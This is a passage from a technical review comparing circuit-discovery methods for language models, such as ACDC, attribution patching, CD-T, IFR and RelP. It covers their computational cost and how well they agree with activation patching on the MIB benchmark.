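| RelP | 2 | 1 | Neither heads nor edges | Activations from both inputs |

The counts for integrated gradients follow Mueller and colleagues, who distinguish a version that changes the model's input in steps from one that changes the activations and repeats the steps for each layer. For patching, *Query Circuits* (2025), a paper on finding a circuit for a single prompt, counts two forward passes per edge. One pass per edge is enough if the program stores and reuses the contrast activations, as ACDC does.

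ACDC can need fewer passes than the table shows because it can skip the edges into a node it has already cut off from the output. It tests each edge at most once, so its passes grow roughly with the square of the number of nodes, although Syed and colleagues write that they grow exponentially. GPT-2 large has 720 heads, five times as many as GPT-2 small, and about 811,000 edges by the same method of counting, 25 times as many.

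For every method in the table, the amount of computation is proportional to the number of examples. Longer texts require more computation per pass, and they also add nodes if the researcher treats each head at each position separately. With 15 tokens, GPT-2 small has 2,160 such nodes, so patching them all takes 15 times as many passes as patching whole heads. Conmy and colleagues left positions out of their docstring graph because including them would have made the search much slower. Methods based on a backward pass don't need these extra passes, because the backward pass already returns a gradient for every position.

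Methods that use a backward pass need more memory than patching. A forward pass can discard a layer's activations once later layers have used them, but a backward pass needs them all, so its memory use grows with the number of layers. Other methods reach a memory limit sooner. For example, learning a mask over the edges needed too much memory for Mueller and colleagues to run it on their larger models.

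### What CD-T saves

CD-T splits one source head at a time and carries the two parts forward. Hsu and colleagues estimate that each decomposition takes about as much compute as a forward pass, and often less, because the program can reuse everything computed before the source head and stop at the target. Patching can also reuse the earlier layers.

CD-T's first round therefore takes about as much computation as patching every head. For the 25 IOI sentences that Hsu and colleagues used, either method needs 3,600 runs, not counting the ordinary passes. CD-T then needs further rounds, and a round that targets heads in layer 9, for example, splits 108 earlier heads again. The method also runs the reference texts to get each head's average activation, and its pruning step tests the circuit by ablation, with one forward pass per example for each head it tries to remove.

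CD-T's large saving is relative to edge-by-edge search, which takes about 225 times as many passes as a round of CD-T. But edge-by-edge search gives more detailed results, because CD-T combines direct and indirect influence in one score and so doesn't identify edges. Patching could also measure this combined influence without testing each edge. A researcher could patch one head at a time, let the model recompute the rest, and record how every later head changes. Doing this for all heads would take 144 runs and would measure each head's total effect on later heads.

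### What IFR adds to its single pass

IFR needs only one forward pass, but it must then measure how close each head's vectors are to the state they help form. In a 15-token sentence, each head connects 120 pairs of positions, because every token can attend to itself and the tokens before it. The full graph for 144 heads therefore requires 17,280 distances, but tracing the routes for one prediction requires only the distances at states that remain in the graph.

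This work grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens has about 72 million head-and-token pairs, each with a vector of 768 numbers. Storing all the vectors at once would take about 220 gigabytes at standard precision, so a program has to process them in batches. IFR therefore needs very little compute on the short sentences in circuit benchmarks, but the compute for a single forward pass is a poor estimate of what IFR needs on a long document.

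### Checking the measured times

Ferrando and Voita report that IFR took 5 seconds on 50 IOI examples, making it around 100 times as fast as ACDC, which took 8 minutes. They took the ACDC time from Conmy and colleagues' paper, so differences in hardware and code may account for some of the gap. ACDC also returns one circuit for all 50 examples, while IFR returns a separate graph for each.

Hsu and colleagues report a larger gap, with CD-T taking seconds and ACDC often taking hours. Their ACDC runs took longer even though both ACDC times come from an Nvidia A100 graphics processor and Hsu and colleagues used half as many IOI examples.

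The settings probably explain why the reported running times for ACDC differ. Conmy and colleagues finished in 8 minutes because they did not divide heads into queries, keys and values, which reduced the graph to about a third of its size. They also used a fairly high threshold, so ACDC removed most edges and had fewer nodes left to examine. They say that larger runs, which kept more than 10% of the edges, sometimes took several hours. Hsu and colleagues averaged the running time over a range of thresholds, and a few slow runs can greatly raise such an average.

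Both figures are correct, but they measure different tasks. Eight minutes is the time to find one small circuit at a threshold someone has already chosen, while hours is closer to the time needed to explore many thresholds. IFR would be much more than a hundred times faster than the slower runs.

In *Query Circuits*, ACDC, which patches edges one by one, took about 18,000 seconds (five hours) to find the circuit for a single IOI prompt in GPT-2 large. Edge attribution patching and its integrated-gradient version, which use gradients to estimate the effects of patching, each took less than 10 seconds on the same task.

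### Neurons and the edges between them

Exact patching becomes impractical at the level of neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons at each token position, and patching them one at a time would take as many forward passes. RelP scores them all with one backward pass. Arora and colleagues count ten backward passes for integrated gradients, the method they compared with RelP. They used the version that interpolates activations, for which Mueller and colleagues describe repeating the steps for each layer. If that repetition is needed here, the gap would be wider on this 32-layer model.

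Scoring edges between neurons takes more compute. The 1,000 highest-ranked neurons can have up to 500,000 edges between them on each example, and a single backward pass from the output is no longer enough to score these edges.

The two methods need different amounts of compute because their graphs treat attention differently. When every head and MLP is a node, a source's output reaches a target's input unchanged through the residual stream. Edge attribution patching can therefore multiply the change in the source's output by the gradient at the target's input, and one backward pass computes all those gradients. In Arora and colleagues' graphs, a direct edge can also pass through attention heads, so the program has to trace back from each target neuron separately.

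That means up to about 1,000 gradient calculations per example, although those for neurons in early layers cover only part of the network. Arora and colleagues run these calculations one after another and say this leaves much of the processor's capacity unused. Running several at once would save time but wouldn't reduce the total arithmetic. Their method saves memory by not loading sparse autoencoders alongside the model.

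### Attribution patching as the rival

Most of the large compute savings these methods show over ACDC disappear when they are compared with attribution patching. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four forward passes per example, however many heads or edges the model has. RelP takes the same amount. LRP takes about three because it needs no contrast run, and IFR can take even less on short texts.

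The first round of CD-T on GPT-2 small takes about 36 times as much computation as attribution patching, and on a model with 720 heads the ratio would be about 180. Hsu and colleagues nevertheless measured similar running times for the two methods. On a small model with short sentences, both finish so quickly that fixed overhead, such as preparing the data, may account for much of the time. Their result therefore gives little reason to expect similar times on larger models.

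RelP's clearest remaining computational advantage is over integrated gradients, which adds a forward and a backward pass for each step, whereas RelP needs only one backward pass. With five or ten steps, integrated gradients therefore takes roughly five or ten times as much computation. The difference hardly matters when both methods take less than 10 seconds, but it would matter when scoring thousands of prompts in a large model.

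Scores that take little compute can also make exact patching practical. Syed and colleagues recommend using attribution patching to discard most edges, then running ACDC on the remainder. If 1,000 edges remain, ACDC needs at most about 1,000 passes per example instead of 32,491. Any decomposition method that scores edges could be used for the first step instead.

Without such a filter, exact patching is hard to use even as a standard for judging faster methods. Syed and colleagues applied it to every edge of the small docstring model but found that doing so for GPT-2 small required too much compute. Mueller and colleagues were able to run it on GPT-2 small and the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, using fewer examples than for the other methods, but not on their models with 2 and 8 billion parameters.

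### The researcher's time

Attribution patching works on almost any architecture, because standard software already calculates gradients, but researchers have to write contrast inputs for each new task. They also have to name the answers to compare. ACDC usually avoids this by using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the model's predictions have moved overall, which doesn't require specifying the right answer. Attribution patching can't use this score, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero in the unaltered model, so every gradient there is zero. RelP has the same restriction, since its backward pass also starts from the gradient of the score.

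LRP needs no contrast input, but it needs rules suited to each architecture. Arras and colleagues explain that implementing LRP with modified gradients requires rewriting only the nonlinear layers, whereas older LRP software replaces the backward calculation of every layer. ALTI-Logit, the forerunner of IFR that explains a chosen logit, needs a specially designed second forward pass. Arras and colleagues adapted it to Llama's attention and normalization but did not attempt BERT, whose different placement of normalization would have required a substantial redesign.

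A set of rules can be reused for every task on a model family, so someone studying many behaviours of one model gains most from methods that need only rules. A set of contrast inputs can be reused on every model that is able to do the task, so someone comparing many models on one behaviour gains most from attribution patching.

RelP in its usual form needs both rules and contrast inputs, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that choosing rules for each model is extra work. CD-T likewise needs its own equations for each type of layer and a set of reference texts. Hsu and colleagues report that they also had to tune settings such as the number of heads to keep in each round. This preparation can take hours even when the computation takes seconds, and none of the published running times include it.

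## Agreement with patching on shared tests

Any of three measurements can be the basis for claiming that a decomposition method agrees with patching: how much its circuit overlaps with one found by hand, how closely its scores track patching effects, or how well its circuit works when everything else is ablated. A method can do well on one and badly on another.

### What each kind of agreement shows

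CD-T's ROC AUC of 97% and IFR's match with the IOI heads are both based on overlap with a manual circuit. High overlap is good evidence that a method can find what researchers found by patching, but low overlap is harder to interpret because the manual circuit may be incomplete, as the docstring circuit was.

Overlap also depends on whether researchers compare nodes or edges. *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) searches for whole paths from the input embeddings to the logits, removing one path at a time and measuring the change in the output. On IOI, it recovered 97.5% of the manual circuit's nodes but only 47.6% of its edges. Both figures exclude the nodes and edges it found outside the manual circuit.

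Correlation with patching effects can be measured without a manually identified circuit. RelP's average correlations of 0.84 to 0.93 on IOI show that a fast score can approximate a slow measurement of one component at a time, but not that the highest-scoring components work together as a circuit. Even exact patching, which correlates perfectly with itself, doesn't find the best circuits on every task, so a high correlation doesn't guarantee the best circuit.

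Faithfulness is the only one of the three measures that tests the circuit's components together. But it can't show that no other circuit works, and it depends on the kind of ablation used. Seth and colleagues built six separate diagnostics into their library partly because earlier work had found that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of methods.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

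Mueller and colleagues designed their benchmark, MIB, to compare methods by faithfulness under fixed conditions. It has four tasks:

- IOI
- addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, with the answer stated in the prompt
- ARC, a set of grade-school science questions in an Easy and a Challenge version

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). GPT-2 small can do only IOI, and other models also fail at some tasks, leaving 11 combinations of model and task.

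Every example comes with a fixed contrast input. In one IOI example, Nick and John visit a car dealership, and Nick then offers someone a nail. The contrast input replaces the second "Nick" with "Bob", so no name repeats. Contrast inputs for arithmetic use different numbers, and those for the multiple-choice tasks change the order or labels of the answers. To test a circuit, the benchmark's code sets everything outside the circuit to its value on the contrast input, then calculates faithfulness.

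A single circuit size would be an arbitrary choice, so Mueller and colleagues test circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. They combine the results into the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD):

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

Here f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the edges. CMD is the average distance between the circuit's faithfulness and 1, so 0 is a perfect score. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under f(k). It is higher for circuits that do the task better, even if they outperform the full model.

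Mueller and colleagues estimate the integral by joining the ten measured points with straight lines. Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing until all the edges are present. The distance is then 1 at every measurement up to k = 0.5, and the line falls from 1 to 0 between k = 0.5 and k = 1, so the CMD is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Random circuits score between 0.68 and 0.75 on the benchmark, so they recover almost nothing even with half the edges.

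The formula also gives little weight to small circuits. A method whose circuits recover none of the model's performance with 2% of the edges and all of it with 5% would have a CMD of about 0.03, which is close to the best scores on most tasks. In GPT-2 small, 2% is about 650 edges, whereas ACDC's greater-than circuit has 68. A low CMD is therefore weak evidence that a method can find a circuit small enough for a person to read.

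### Information flow routes on the benchmark

IFR is the only method from the original comparison that neither patches nor estimates the effects of patching. In Ferrando and Voita's version, the graph's nodes are residual stream states. Mueller and colleagues had to adapt it to a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs, so they applied the same importance formula to each node's whole input, comparing that input with the output of every node that feeds into it.

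The importances of the edges into each node sum to 1, even if the node matters little to the answer, so taking the highest-scoring edges from the whole graph doesn't work. Mueller and colleagues instead start at the output and repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge that leads into the circuit so far. This method can still add an edge into a minor node before an edge into an important one, if the minor node gets most of its input from one source.

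The adaptation's formula also gives an earlier component the same importance to every head in a later layer, because those heads all read the same residual stream. For example, it can't identify which head in layer 9 uses the output of an S-inhibition head.

The table shows the CMD for IFR, random circuits and three forms of edge attribution patching. The "averages" version scores edges using average activations instead of contrast inputs. The version in the last column uses integrated gradients, moving the model's input in steps.

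| Task | Model | Random | IFR | Attribution, averages | Attribution, contrast inputs | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| IOI | Qwen-2.5 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| IOI | Gemma-2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| IOI | Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
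| Multiple choice | Qwen-2.5 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Multiple choice | Gemma-2 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| ARC Easy | Gemma-2 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ARC Easy | Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| ARC Challenge | Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Average | | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

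Mueller and colleagues describe IFR as significantly better than random circuits in most cases, which overstates its advantage. IFR is better in eight of the 11 rows, but by at least 0.1 in only five. On IOI, it clearly beats random circuits only in GPT-2 and does worse than random in the two largest models, even though Ferrando and Voita had shown that it finds mostly the right heads on that task.

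Mueller and colleagues also scored the methods on a private test set, with new names and objects for IOI. Most of IFR's scores hardly changed, but its score on ARC Challenge improved from 0.76 to 0.53, so that row of the table is unreliable. On IOI in Llama, IFR got worse, with a CMD of 0.89 and a CPR of 0.11. The CPR would have been at least 0.25 if faithfulness had never fallen below 0, so at some sizes IFR's circuit did worse than a model with every edge ablated. This may be because IFR's importances have no sign, so its circuits can include heads that make the right answer less likely without the heads that normally outweigh them.

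Arithmetic is the exception, with a CMD of 0.22. Ferrando and Voita found that the most important heads for addition in Llama 2 were among the least important on ordinary text. If the same is true of Llama 3.1, most of the largest vectors in the residual stream during addition may come from the calculation. A measure based on size and direction would then be better at identifying the components that matter for the task.

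### A model with a known circuit

Nobody knows the complete circuit for any of these tasks in a normally trained model. Mueller and colleagues therefore also trained a small transformer, with six layers and four heads per layer, to carry out a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Because this circuit is known, a method's edge scores can be checked against it. The measure is again ROC AUC, but for edges instead of heads.

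| Method | ROC AUC |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, moving activations | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching, averages | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching, contrast inputs | 0.73 |
| IFR | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, moving the input | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 |

On this test, IFR ties with the method that did best overall on the real models. This is the strongest evidence that IFR can find the right edges, but it comes from one small model with an artificial circuit. The test is also noisy. Random rankings should score 0.5 on average, but three of them averaged 0.44, so the differences among scores from 0.71 to 0.78 may be noise.

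The exact patching result of 0.28 is stranger, because it is well below chance. The ranking still contains information, since reversing it would give 0.72. That suggests a problem with the signs of the scores or with the set-up, more than a failure to detect the relevant edges. Whatever the cause, the methods rank very differently on this model than on the real ones.

### RelP on Llama 3.1

Arora and colleagues added RelP to the benchmark by replacing the gradients with its coefficients in two of the existing methods, plain edge attribution patching and the integrated-gradient version that moves the input. They tested it only on Llama 3.1, averaged three runs, and reported the better RelP variant.

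RelP's CMD was 0.01 on IOI, 0.00 on arithmetic, 0.11 on multiple choice and 0.15 on both versions of ARC. Its average was 0.08, the same as plain attribution patching with contrast inputs. Integrated gradients averaged 0.10 when moving the input and 0.16 when moving activations, and IFR averaged 0.59.

The results in Arora and colleagues' table support only a tie for best attribution method on the benchmark, although they call RelP the best. RelP ranks first alone on only one task, ARC Challenge, where it scores 0.15 and plain attribution patching scores 0.18 (lower is better). Choosing the better variant after seeing the results also gives RelP a small advantage. The scores do show that LRP's rules don't worsen the results at this level of detail, even with frozen attention weights, and that RelP matches integrated gradients without several backward passes.

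The comparison leaves RelP little room to improve on plain attribution patching, which already scores within 0.01 of perfect on IOI and arithmetic. This is surprising because attribution patching's estimates matched activation patching poorly in Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' tests, with correlations of at most 0.47 on Qwen2-7B, a model of similar size. The models and nodes differ, but together the results suggest that scores can be poor estimates of individual effects and still identify a faithful set of edges, at least when the set can be fairly large. It would have been useful to include GPT-2, where RelP improved the estimates most.

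### Why the scores differ

The most obvious explanation for IFR's poor results is that the benchmark ablates with contrast inputs, which favors methods that also use them to score edges. Mueller and colleagues expected this advantage, and it appears in the table. Attribution patching has an average CMD of 0.19 when it scores edges with average activations and 0.08 when it uses contrast inputs.

Brunello and colleagues found a larger effect when they ran their path method with and without a contrast input. On IOI in GPT-2, the CMD was 0.28 when they removed each path and 0.02 when they replaced it with its value on the contrast input. Removing a path is an intervention, so the lack of a contrast input can also worsen the results of methods that aren't decompositions. On Qwen-2.5, however, removal and replacement gave almost equal CMDs, at 0.58 and 0.57 for IOI and 0.53 and 0.54 for multiple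 choice. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search found too few edges in the deeper model for the choice to matter.

The contrast input explains only part of IFR's deficit. It may explain most of the deficit on GPT-2, where attribution patching gets 0.29 without contrast inputs and IFR gets 0.42. But averaged over all 11 rows, IFR is 0.42 behind attribution patching with averages, which is only 0.12 behind attribution patching with contrast inputs. The task score is probably a more important difference. Attribution patching multiplies each activation by the gradient of the difference between two answers, while IFR uses no information about the answers. RelP uses both the task score and the contrast input, so its success doesn't show which of them a decomposition needs more.

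Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide similar evidence in *Beyond Patching*, with a newer method that ranks heads and MLP weight matrices without any contrast input. They calculate the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the weights on several paraphrases of each prompt, then look for directions that the gradients share. On 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the method roughly matched or beat attribution patching when the chosen components were replaced with their values on a corrupted input. They also report perfect precision among the top ten heads for IOI. The method doesn't decompose activations, and these tests were separate from MIB, but they show that a search can do well under contrast ablation without using contrast inputs.

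Another reason for the differences is that the effects of single edges don't add up to the effect of a circuit. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tested this almost directly. Researchers usually build a circuit greedily, adding one high-scoring edge after another. They instead used integer linear programming to find the connected set of edges with the highest total score. If the effects added up, a higher total should have meant a better circuit. The totals rose considerably, but on the validation data the optimization alone raised CPR in only two of six model-task combinations and slightly lowered it in the other four.

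Nikankin and colleagues also recalculated the scores on ten random resamples of the data. The sign of the score changed between samples for 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 on IOI and 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple choice. They conclude that the scores differ from the edges' true importance. Their scores came from integrated gradients, but a decomposition that scores edges individually and then combines the best ones has the same problem.

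Exact patching shows that measuring single edges more accurately wouldn't solve this. The table gives the CMD of exact patching in the three cases where Mueller and colleagues could run it. The last column is for a method that learns which edges the model can do without, ablating many at once during training.

| Task and model | Exact edge patching | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, moving activations | Learned mask |
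|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

On Qwen-2.5, circuits built from effects measured by exact patching were much worse than circuits built from gradient estimates of the same effects. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching, which may explain some of the gap. They also point to the assumption that each edge acts independently. Integrated gradients may have an advantage because they average gradients over several intermediate states, which shows how an edge behaves when other parts of the model have changed too. But considering many edges together doesn't fully solve the problem, since the learned mask does this and was not the best method in any of these cases.

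Disagreement with exact patching is therefore not always a fault. A decomposition that copied it perfectly would have inherited a score of 0.49.

### The 2025 shared task and the missing entries

The benchmark became a public competition in 2025, and its leaderboard is still open to new entries. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. None was a form of contextual decomposition or LRP. CD-T isn't in the benchmark's original results either, so the evidence that it agrees with patching comes from its overlap with manual circuits and from Hsu and colleagues' own ablation tests.

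The one attempt to use a decomposition in the competition failed. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined the scores of several methods because different methods might have different biases. They tried including IFR, which meant rescaling the other methods' scores so that the edges into each node summed to 1, as IFR's do. The results were clearly weaker than those of integrated gradients alone, so they dropped IFR. Their best entry averaged three forms of attribution patching with a learned mask. On the private test set, it had an average CPR of 1.83, compared with 1.59 for integrated gradients, but the average CMD was 0.03 for both.

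Arad and colleagues find that the best method depends on the measure. The gains came mainly from combining existing scores and selecting edges more carefully. Both techniques could use scores from a decomposition, so RelP scores might still help when combined with others, even though IFR scores did not.

CD-T would be at a disadvantage on this benchmark because it scores nodes. MIB counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, and a single head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 of them, or 1.3% of the total, which is too many for the benchmark's four smallest circuits. Mueller and colleagues scored individual entries of each node's output to reduce this problem, but attribution patching on nodes still had a CMD of 0.38 on IOI in GPT-2, compared with 0.03 on edges. A poor score for CD-T might therefore reflect how the benchmark measures circuit size more than the quality of CD-T's ranking.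 The fairest comparison would be with other methods that score nodes.

Seth and colleagues now include CD-T, RelP, attribution patching, ACDC and a method based on IFR in one library with a common score format, so the methods can be compared on the same tests. They have tested their CD-T code on four model families, but their code for RelP and the IFR method only on IOI in GPT-2.

### How far patching agrees with itself

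A low overlap between a circuit found by decomposition and one found by patching means little unless we know how much two patching circuits overlap. For instance, Li and Subramani found that RelP and integrated gradients shared 23% of their nodes, but this is hard to judge without the overlap between two runs of the same method on different samples.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found 75 largely interchangeable ACDC circuits for a copying task. The circuits varied even between repeated runs on tokens of the same frequency. But in every model with more than 70 million parameters, the edges that most token-frequency groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

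Such a result could mean the tests were too weak to detect real differences. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. The same analysis then found circuits that differed in function as well as structure.

The method of comparison can also create or hide agreement. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs. They compared circuits from an ordinary model with circuits from one in which 75% of the weights were fixed at zero. The overlap between groups of connections was low, sometimes close to that of random selections, but the overlap between each circuit's ten highest-ranked heads was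 much higher.

Much of that higher figure came from the many heads with equal scores, because a fixed rule for breaking ties tends to choose the same heads from both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. IFR's scores on MIB also contain ties, because every head in a layer gets the same importances for its inputs. Listing the heads in a different order could therefore change the measured overlap between IFR's edges and a patching circuit.

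Decomposition methods and patching can agree more consistently on conclusions than on edges. When Zhang and colleagues compared English and Chinese, IFR and path patching mostly supported the same claims about which heads the two languages share.

Bayat Makou and colleagues' approach could test whether the same is true of decomposition and patching more generally. Researchers would run each method on several samples, keep the edges that recur, and check whether the edges found by only one method improve the other's circuit. If those edges don't help, the two methods have probably found different versions of the same mechanism. If they help on some inputs and not on others, the methods disagree about the mechanism. None of the comparisons on MIB includes this step.
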